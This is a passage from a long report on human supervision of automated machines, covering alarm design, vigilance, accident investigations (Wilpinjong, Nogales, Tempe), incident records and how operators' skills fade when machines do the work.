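Software can help supervisors by ranking alarms without suppressing any. It might list a truck blocking the haul road above a roller that has stopped at the end of its strip. Bainbridge thought that operators of large plants would need some automatic analysis of alarms to find the right place quickly, and warned that too many flashing lights would confuse them. But the ranking can be wrong, and a supervisor who trusts it may never look at the bottom of the list.

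In an air traffic control simulation with 192 participants, some had automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft, and some also had a display that highlighted the conflicts. When the automation failed once but the highlighting still worked, participants with both noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those with the automation alone, and 8 percentage points fewer of them missed it.

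When the highlighting also failed, the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than among people who had never had it. People who had only the highlighting did worst when it failed, with a miss rate 42 points higher than that of people with only the conflict-resolving automation. They had apparently relied on the display to guide where they looked. An alarm should therefore use different sensors from the system it checks, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

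Designers can also display what the machine is doing and its confidence level. A lecture published by NASA concludes that this transparency can reduce the problems people have when highly automated systems fail, because it helps them stay aware of what is happening. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

Transparency also takes up attention. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with computer advice because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A supervisor of 14 machines could not read 14 running confidence estimates. It would probably work better to show uncertainty only when it could change what the supervisor does, such as when a truck's software cannot distinguish a person from a cone in front of it.

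### Practice and test faults

Handing control back to people from time to time keeps them involved. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the benefit of handing back control as an established finding and reproduces it in a computer model of human performance. The model helps explain the finding but is not further evidence for it, because its developers already knew what the model had to reproduce.

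Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Some operators may want manual control anyway. At one automated plant, the night crew switched the process to manual whenever managers were away.

If three controllers on a linked site take turns driving a machine manually for 20 minutes each in a 12-hour shift, one of them is busy practising for an hour in total, or about 8 per cent of the shift. This causes little disruption when colleagues watch the other machines. Under the rule proposed by Japan's labour ministry panel, a supervisor working alone would have to stop the rest of the fleet for each practice session, so a simulator would be more practical.

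Another idea is to inject test faults so that supervisors encounter problems more often, and vigilance experiments give some reason to expect this to work. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2 to 36 per cent. When targets were more common, people reported more of them but also made more false reports. Test faults could therefore lead to needless interventions, each of which might halt a fleet.

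Bainbridge adds that making the automation fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Showing a false reading on the supervisor's screen is safer than causing a real fault in a truck, especially if the system reveals the test right after the supervisor responds, which also provides useful feedback. Until then, the supervisor must still treat every alarm as real. If a site ran many tests, supervisors might start to assume that the next alarm was also a test.

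### Rare faults and short experiments

Faults are far more common in laboratory experiments than in real operations. The vigilance experiments presented 30 targets an hour, which is 6,000 times the real rate if a fleet has one silent fault every 200 hours. Since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, miss rates are probably higher in a working control room than in these experiments.

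Other differences work in the opposite direction. In most experiments, failures happen at random and at a fixed rate, so participants can learn only how often to expect them. Experienced staff, unlike students in a two-hour experiment, can learn that trucks tend to lose their position beside a certain rock face or that sensors get blocked after rain, and watch more closely at those times.

Researchers can make a failure rare by having it happen only once per participant, as in the air traffic simulation, but each person then provides only one result. An experiment needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent. Researchers could feasibly recruit 160 students for two groups, but not yet 160 people who have supervised driverless bulldozers.

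Records from working sites cover many more hours than any experiment, but they usually include a failure that nobody noticed only if it later caused damage or hurt someone.

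## What accident investigations and incident reports show

Accident investigators can sometimes establish exactly what a supervisor was looking at when a machine failed, as they did at an Australian coal mine where a trainee was running three driverless bulldozers.

### Three bulldozers and an excavator

At Wilpinjong in New South Wales, bulldozers push rock and soil off the coal along parallel strips called slots. The operator sits in a trailer, drives the first pass of each slot remotely and then lets the bulldozer repeat it. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes how one of these bulldozers hit an occupied excavator on 27 May 2019.

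The excavator was clearing loose rock behind the slots, where a ridge of soil was supposed to separate it from the bulldozers. After lunch, the excavator driver discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and an experienced instructor. Nobody mentioned where each bulldozer was, and the driver assumed all three had moved to the southern end.

At about 1.40 pm, the excavator passed the end of the ridge and entered a slot where a bulldozer was working. The trainee had been watching a second bulldozer, then switched to a third, which had stopped, and was looking for the fault. The first bulldozer reversed into the excavator and pushed it 1.5 metres sideways. It hit the excavator several more times as it kept driving towards its programmed position, and stopped after 14 seconds only because its tracks were slipping. The excavator's driver, who was unhurt, could not get through on the busy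 radio until the bulldozer had stopped.

The bulldozer could not detect the excavator, which lacked one of the mine's two tracking systems and had a damaged sensor that disabled the other. The people involved also made mistakes. The driver entered an active slot, and the operators had not reset the cameras that overlooked the whole area. But the mine had gone from one driverless bulldozer in 2015 to four in 2018 without assessing whether more machines required more protection. It had considered collision avoidance for crewed machines but decided it was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, it installed a system that stops any bulldozer within 20 metres of the excavator.

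The takeover rule proposed by Japan's labour ministry panel would probably not have required the trainee to stop the other bulldozers, because the trainee was diagnosing a fault, not driving. The instructor's presence did not prevent the collision, so a second person may not help unless one of the two is assigned to watch the rest of the fleet.

### Haul trucks that turned or restarted unexpectedly

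WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-time collision at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. A control room operator sent a driverless truck round a loop to line it up under an excavator. The loop existed in the control software, but nothing on the ground marked the junction. A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and detected the cart too late to avoid it. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

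The driver had a screen that showed the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going. This seems a minor lapse, since someone driving at night also has to watch the road. The mine made a more serious mistake by opening a road in the software without marking it or telling the people who might meet a truck there.

A near miss at another site shows how repairing one fault can restart other machines. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mines department, DMIRS, describes how a failed communications trailer caused two driverless trucks to stop. The trucks were still connected to the control system, which had stopped them to keep them out of a "safety bubble" around nearby vehicles that had lost contact. Staff believed the trucks themselves had lost contact and sent two people to drive them away.

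Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the vehicles that had lost contact. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared, and both trucks resumed their previous task just as the two people were about to board them. Each truck sounded its horn twice before moving. One person got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

The trucks followed their programming but failed to detect the people beside them, who had not checked the lights showing which mode the trucks were in. The organisation had too little backup in its network, had not made the modes clear to staff, and let them override critical safety functions.

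Japanese contractors stop every unmanned machine before anyone enters. This practice would reduce this risk, but only if clearing a fault cannot cancel the stop. The person going in needs a way to lock the machine, and it must stay locked until that person releases it.

### A switch between consoles at Nogales

Taking over control can also create a new fault. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used recorded data to reconstruct the flight in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

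The control station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a border agent who operated the camera. The lever that controlled the engine's fuel on the pilot's console adjusted the camera's iris on the agent's console. The agent usually left it in the middle position, which would cut off the fuel if the pilot transferred flight control to that console.

When a drone pilot's console froze, the pilot switched to another one without using the checklist, which required matching the levers on the two consoles first. The engine lost its fuel. A warning went off four seconds after the switch, but it sounded the same as every other warning, and a technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The pilot saw the drone losing height but didn't know why.

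The crew then cut the radio link because a drone without a link was programmed to climb and follow a set route, but without engine power it could only descend. The last data arrived two minutes and six seconds after the switch, and the drone soon sank too low for the crew to regain contact. It crashed within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody.

The pilot skipped the checklist, and the equipment made that dangerous. The pilot had flown an earlier Predator for 519 hours, but that model had no such lever. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B and had not completed the training module on transferring control in the air. Customs had allowed the pilot to fly only if an instructor was in the control station, but the instructor was in another building.

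The organisations also had earlier warnings. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), consoles had frozen nine times in the three months before the crash, and staff had come to treat this as routine. Before the flight, a technician had swapped circuit boards between the two consoles, which might have moved the fault to the backup. In 2004, the engine of a similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard had also stopped after a switch between consoles, but the crew restarted it.

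The manufacturer later proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. A similar block in a remote station for construction machines could prevent a lever left in the wrong position from dropping a bulldozer's blade when an operator takes over.

### A test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator was sitting in the car and had only that one machine to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator.

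| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and withholds emergency braking for one second | Still looking down |
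| 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the road, although she was crossing it. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking, and relied on the operator to act during it. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

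The operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and the operator spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. This lapse was more obvious than the gradual loss of attention in vigilance experiments, though the NTSB also links it to complacency about automation.

Uber had removed much of the protection against such a lapse. The previous autumn, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system during automated driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.

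Stricter licensing would probably not have helped. Uber's operator had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience and fatigue as factors. Uber later put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Blame, hindsight and missing counts

Early accounts of an accident often focus on the last person who could have prevented it. Based on preliminary information, FlightGlobal reported that "operator error" had caused the Nogales crash. The NTSB's final statement of cause also began with the pilot's failure to use the checklist. But only two of its 17 recommendations to Customs concerned pilot training. The others covered matters such as the design of the controls, maintenance and having a backup pilot.

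Hindsight can make a missed hazard seem easier to spot than it was. Four days after the Tempe crash, police tested how far away the pedestrian would have been visible. An officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. The officer knew someone would be there, so the test shows that the view was clear but not how soon an attentive operator at 45 mph would have noticed the pedestrian.

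Investigations also cannot show how common a dangerous practice is. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but nobody knows how often their operators looked at phones, which makes it impossible to calculate how much distraction increased the risk of a crash. Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Since it usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation, the real number may have been much higher.

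Minor incidents do not always predict serious ones. Before one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian crossing the road at night in Tempe, the company's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. A manager relying on this record would have worried about rear-end collisions rather than pedestrians crossing at night. Near misses are still worth counting, but their type matters.

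### Surgical robots and drones

Large databases of incident reports can reveal patterns that individual investigations cannot. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports on surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. In about 15 per cent of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into a patient.

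The researchers also had estimates of the number of operations, so they could calculate a rate. It averaged about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations and stayed fairly constant over the years. The true rate may be higher because hospitals and manufacturers don't report everything, but the robot may not have caused every reported death. The database is meant for problems with devices, so it probably captures broken instruments more reliably than surgeons' bad decisions. These figures describe older robots and are mainly useful as an example of how researchers can calculate a rate when they know how much work the machines did.

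Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reviewed US military drone accidents for the FAA and found that human factors played a part in 21 to 68 per cent of them, depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, mechanical and electrical failures were more common. Wild, Murray and Baxter (2016) also found that equipment problems were more common than human error in 152 civil drone accidents and incidents.

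Such percentages depend heavily on how researchers classify each accident. The Nogales accident could count as technical because the console froze, human because the pilot skipped the checklist, or organisational because the instructor was absent. Williams allowed an accident to have more than one kind of cause. If a database recorded only one kind, contractors would miss most of what they could learn from Nogales.

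### Why construction sites and farms have few records

Most of the well-documented cases with heavy machines come from mining, where driverless fleets are large and some regulators publish incidents. British Columbia has a separate label for autonomous machines. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) lists two loaded driverless trucks that slid in one week, one of them into the oncoming lane. An earlier summary (Government of British Columbia, 2025) includes a worker who boarded a driverless truck without the required protection. The entries are one sentence long and omit machine hours and what the supervisor was doing, but readers can use them to count incidents.

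Elsewhere, the public may learn about an incident from the press or a labour dispute. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that two driverless trucks lost traction and collided at the Jimblebar mine in Western Australia in March 2019. The regulator, quoted by Fully Loaded, said BHP had not applied speed restrictions to the fleet because the bad weather came suddenly. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, reports that a union at BHP's Escondida mine in Chile publicised accidents less than a month after the company announced that it had finished introducing 33 driverless trucks. BHP replied that one of the accidents, a collision between a truck and a mechanical shovel, had not exposed anyone to danger.

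Construction has far fewer driverless machines. The labour ministry's panel heard that they were mostly still in trials, in areas without people. Their small number alone could explain a lack of serious accidents. Suppose that each of the nine autonomous projects that Japan's transport ministry counted in fiscal 2025 had five machines, each working 1,000 hours, for a total of 45,000 machine-hours. If driverless machines had one serious accident every 200,000 hours, the rate assumed for ordinary machines in the Naruse example, there would still be an 80 per cent chance of having none.

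Closed zones also reduce the number of accidents. At Wilpinjong and in the water cart collision, by contrast, a crewed machine was working in the same area as driverless ones. Contractors told the panel it was unclear who is liable when an unmanned machine moves unexpectedly and causes damage. This uncertainty may make companies reluctant to publicise such events.

According to Agri-Pulse, a representative of the farm equipment makers' trade association gave California's safety board larger numbers, saying that more than 500 autonomous machines had accumulated 350,000 "safe use hours". The board also heard at that hearing that farming has 26 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. If each worker works 2,000 hours a year, that is one death every 7.7 million hours, so 350,000 hours of ordinary farm work would have about a 96 per cent chance of passing without a death. The claim is therefore weak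 evidence that the machines are safer, even if it leaves out no accidents.

One board member expected companies to greatly under-report incidents and would trust the data only if unions were involved. Monarch gave a more informative figure, reporting that its tractors had detected and avoided people more than 40,000 times in just over 500 hours. This indicates how often the tractors met people but, like Bluelight's count of roller stops, leaves out anyone the sensors missed.

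The small number of recorded accidents on sites and farms therefore does not show that the machines are safe. Small fleets and closed zones can explain much of it. A serious accident involving a driverless tractor could also go unnoticed in California's reports, which do not identify these tractors separately.

### What a usable record would contain

A useful record would include each machine's working hours and every intervention, near miss and accident, along with the number of machines the supervisor was watching at the time. It should define a near miss precisely, for example as a person or crewed machine coming within 20 metres of a moving unmanned machine. Software could then log most near misses automatically, so the count would depend less on people choosing to report them.

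Here is how an invented contractor might compare smaller and larger fleets:

| | Up to 4 machines per supervisor | 5 to 8 machines per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-hours | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Interventions | 300 | 600 |
| Typical time to notice a stopped machine | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Near misses | 6 | 18 |
| Near misses per 1,000 machine-hours | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The larger fleets had three times as many near misses but worked twice as many hours, so their rate was only 50 per cent higher. With so few events, that difference could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 1.0 and 1.5, the contractor would need about 78,000 machine-hours in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By the earlier rough estimate, that is nearly two seasons of work for a fleet like the one at Naruse, so contractors would have to pool their records.

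They could learn about response times much sooner, because every stopped machine provides a measurement. If a contractor's supervisors took more than twice as long to notice a stopped machine in larger fleets, the contractor would have good reason to shrink the fleets or improve the alarms without waiting for an accident.

For serious events, the record should also show which machine the supervisor was attending to, what was on the screens, who else was watching and what people said. At Nogales, nobody recorded the conversations in the control station or the phone calls during the search, and the NTSB could not judge how well the crew had communicated with air traffic control. In Tempe, video let investigators time the operator's glances. A similar recording at Wilpinjong might have shown whether the instructor was watching the other bulldozers or looking at the same fault as the trainee.

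## How skills fade when machines do the work

A supervisor who makes mistakes when taking control of a robot may have lost a skill or never had it, and an accident report will rarely show which. Trained drivers who move to the control room can lose their driving skills through lack of practice, which psychologists call skill decay. Experts who still do the work can get worse at it once they are used to help from software. Newcomers may never become skilled, because machines now do the work that earlier drivers learned on.

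Researchers need a different kind of study for each of these losses. To measure forgetting, they train people to a standard, keep them away from the task and test them again. To find out whether automation makes experts worse, they have to measure the same people's unaided work before and after they start using it, preferably alongside a group that never does. Newcomers have no earlier skill to compare with, so researchers have to record how much practice they get and compare their skill with that of people who learned without the machines.

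### Forgetting through lack of use

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles and expressed each loss of skill in standard deviations. A change of −1 means that the average person now performs worse than about five in six people did when training ended.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change |
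|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues conclude that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, but the trend is uneven. The measured loss is greater after two weeks than after a year, probably because the studies of short and long breaks used different tasks. Half the results come from breaks of a week or less, and 88 per cent come from laboratories.

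People also lost less skill on physical tasks (−0.75) than on cognitive ones (−1.15), and much less when researchers measured speed (−0.32) than when they measured accuracy (−1.00). If the same holds for heavy machines, a driver who returns to the controls after a long break may work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gives a clearer estimate of the effect of time, based on 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. On average, people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice, and half the speed after about 13 months. For example, a trainee who had cut their errors on a test from 20 to 4 would make about 12 after 6.5 months.

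Losses at work may be smaller. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found an average change of only −0.38 across 111 results, with no clear linear link to the length of the break. Employees may get some unrecorded practice between tests.

These averages cover many kinds of task, so they are only a rough guide for surgeons and drone pilots. Robotic surgeons recommend 20 to 26 operations a year, which would leave only two or three weeks between operations. American drone pilots can keep using their certificates by taking an online course every two years, but someone who had not flown in that time would probably have lost much of their accuracy.

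### Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a classic study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

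The autopilot does much of an airline pilot's flying. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with an on-screen guide to the right control movements, and by hand without the guide. Only two said they practised without the guide at least sometimes, yet most still handled the aircraft well.

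In one phase of flight, pilots did worse with partial automation than with none. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 38 per cent of their assigned speeds if they steered by hand with the guide and an automatic throttle, but only 6 per cent if they controlled everything themselves. Casner and colleagues think the fast pace of this phase may have overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control skills. They suggest that missed speeds and altitudes during the arrival may be due to a problem with the automatic throttle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off. An excavator that levels its own bucket while a person controls the rest might similarly confuse its driver.

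The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

The researchers also created instrument faults and switched off the warnings for them. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and eight of them did so at least four times. Likewise, a supervisor may notice that a truck's reported position looks odd and still send the next truck towards it.

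The more often pilots' thoughts wandered, the more navigation errors they made and the more stall warnings they triggered. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they think about something else. But nobody had tested these pilots before they began using the automation, and the ones who made more errors may always have been less attentive, so the study doesn't show that automation weakened their skills.

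### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

Colonoscopy studies include the earlier measurement that the pilot study lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software was active only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

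In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In roughly the three months after, they did 648 examinations without it and found at least one adenoma in 145 of them, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

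Other changes could explain at least part of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which may just have had an unusually good first period. There was no comparison centre working without the software, and nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking.

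Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. In randomised trials, such software raises the rate by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may exaggerate the benefit, because using the software may have made the doctors worse on the examinations they did without it. A change in patients or workload seems at least as likely an explanation, since it would lower the rate both with and without the software. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

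*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A separate trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), also tested doctors after they had stopped using AI. The analysis covered 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors.

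| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least five millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. However, the estimate for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough that their rate could have fallen to about 23 per cent, a drop almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months to improve between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill.

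Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish doctors may have had a problem that disappears once the software is gone. If so, the doctors had got used to looking less carefully but had not lost the ability to find growths. Such a habit would still matter in a control room, because supervisors have to take over while they still rely on the automation every day.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a Japanese hospital with AI in half its examination rooms in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. This is reassuring, but the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the team included developers of the software.

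The total number of growths may also be the wrong measure. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) notes that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that the software may draw attention to small growths and away from dangerous ones. Supervisors could likewise deal with more alerts than before but miss more of the serious faults, and their employer would not notice this by counting alerts.

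### Trainees who watch instead of operating

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) examines how trainee surgeons learn in conventional and robotic surgery. It draws on two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. Trainees learned conventional surgery well by taking on more and more of the work, but they had a very limited role in robotic surgery.

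*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) explains why surgical trainees get less practice when a robot is used. In a conventional operation, the trainee and the senior surgeon both have their hands in the patient. A robot lets the senior surgeon operate alone, and a trainee would be slower and make more mistakes, so a trainee is lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in a four-hour robotic operation. At that rate, 20 hours at the controls would take 80 operations. UC Santa Barbara quotes Beane's estimate that trainees get ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery than in conventional surgery.

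The few who became skilled often did so by bending the rules. Some trainees from urology, where robots were most common, sought operations in departments whose senior surgeons knew less about robots. Those surgeons let the trainees do more but were less able to spot their mistakes.

Fieldwork like this is better for explaining why trainees lose practice than for measuring how much skill they lose. But surgeons who did not complete the European urology fellowship also most often cited too little time at the controls as the reason.

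Beane describes a similar problem at an investment bank, where junior analysts collected data for senior partners but no longer helped to interpret it. In one group, juniors and partners kept working together. This group was slower and made some mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole job. The group also discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Teaching newcomers therefore has drawbacks, but it also produces people who can tell when the software is wrong.

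### Who will drive when today's operators retire?

Izushi and Hamamoto write that many skilled workers are retiring before they can pass on what they know. To preserve such skills, Kajima uses records of how experienced operators run their machines, along with AI methods, to write programs for its automated fleet. It expects contractors to train controllers instead of many new drivers.

This argument is strong for routine work. At Naruse, the software already reverses dump trucks for up to 600 metres, which Izushi and Hamamoto say would be very difficult for a human driver. But a person still has to recover any truck that breaks down halfway.

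According to the labour ministry's summary of a hearing, the Japan Federation of Construction Contractors said that people licensed to drive ordinary machines now run the unmanned systems and deal with trouble. Equipment manufacturers added that contractors need a way to recover a machine that can no longer run unmanned.

Both sides could be right for now. Izushi and Hamamoto say only that contractors won't need many skilled operators, and most construction sites still employ drivers whom an automated site could hire. But when those drivers retire, their successors may not have had enough practice.

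Suppose a fleet needs one five-minute takeover per shift, and three controllers share this work. If each works 20 shifts a month, each drives for about 33 minutes a month. An operator in a cab drives for longer than that in the first hour of one shift. Driving 33 minutes a month might keep an experienced driver from forgetting everything, but it would probably not be enough for a newcomer to learn the skill.

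The remaining work is also badly suited to beginners. Trainees usually start with easy tasks, but on a dam the software takes over the flat, repetitive layers first and leaves people the edges and the breakdowns. Kajima will probably also need skilled drivers to improve its software, since somebody has to notice when the machines are handling a new kind of soil badly.

Neither Kajima nor the federation has supported its case with measurements of drivers' skills. Evidence about pilots and doctors is only a rough guide to how skills fade in people who drive bulldozers or tractors. A better study would test drivers on a simulator when they move to the control room and again after six and 12 months, and compare them with colleagues who keep driving. It would need about 64 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so contractors would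 have to run it together.

### Ways to keep the skill

Refresher training has the most evidence behind it, at least on timing. If people lose half their gain in accuracy in 6.5 months, a yearly refresher comes too late for many of them. With a refresher every three months, they would lose a little under a quarter of that gain between sessions, assuming a steady decline.

People who have learned a skill thoroughly may need fewer refreshers. MITRE (2021) describes an experiment on a tracking task in which rehearsal helped people who had trained for up to eight days but made no difference to those who had trained for ten. People with five days of training or less did best when they rehearsed the whole task. Controllers who have taken only a short course should therefore probably practise a complete takeover, including finding the right machine and making the others safe as well as driving.

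Simulators are a practical way to maintain operators' skills, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that they can do so for pilots' cognitive skills. The simulator should use the same screens and controls as the real control room. Arthur and colleagues found an average skill loss of 0.94 standard deviations when the test resembled the training and 2.07 when it did not, although the second figure is based on only four results. Beane argues that newcomers also need to struggle with real work and recover from their own mistakes, so a simulator is probably more useful for keeping a skill than for learning it.

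The evidence for regular manual work, which Bainbridge recommended, is weaker. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, pilots who had recently practised flying by hand performed no better during arrival and approach. But the study had only 16 pilots, most of whom flew well anyway, so it could easily have missed a benefit. Casner and colleagues also think flying by hand while following the on-screen guide is not enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp. Drivers should therefore spend part of each practice session with driver assistance turned off.

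Recurrent tests help only if they include faults that people don't expect. Pilots whose airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed in the simulator, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures. The first attempt should count most, because a supervisor with a truck stuck on a haul road can't practise first. *Procedural skill retention and decay* also warns that people can relearn a skill while researchers are testing how much they remember.

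Another option is to give all the takeovers to remote drivers who do little else. If ten fleets each need one five-minute takeover per shift, a single driver gets 50 minutes of practice. The driver would know less about each site, and some fleets would have to wait while the driver helped another. But a trainee who handled half the takeovers under supervision would get 25 minutes at the controls per shift, more than most of Beane's trainee surgeons got in a four-hour operation.
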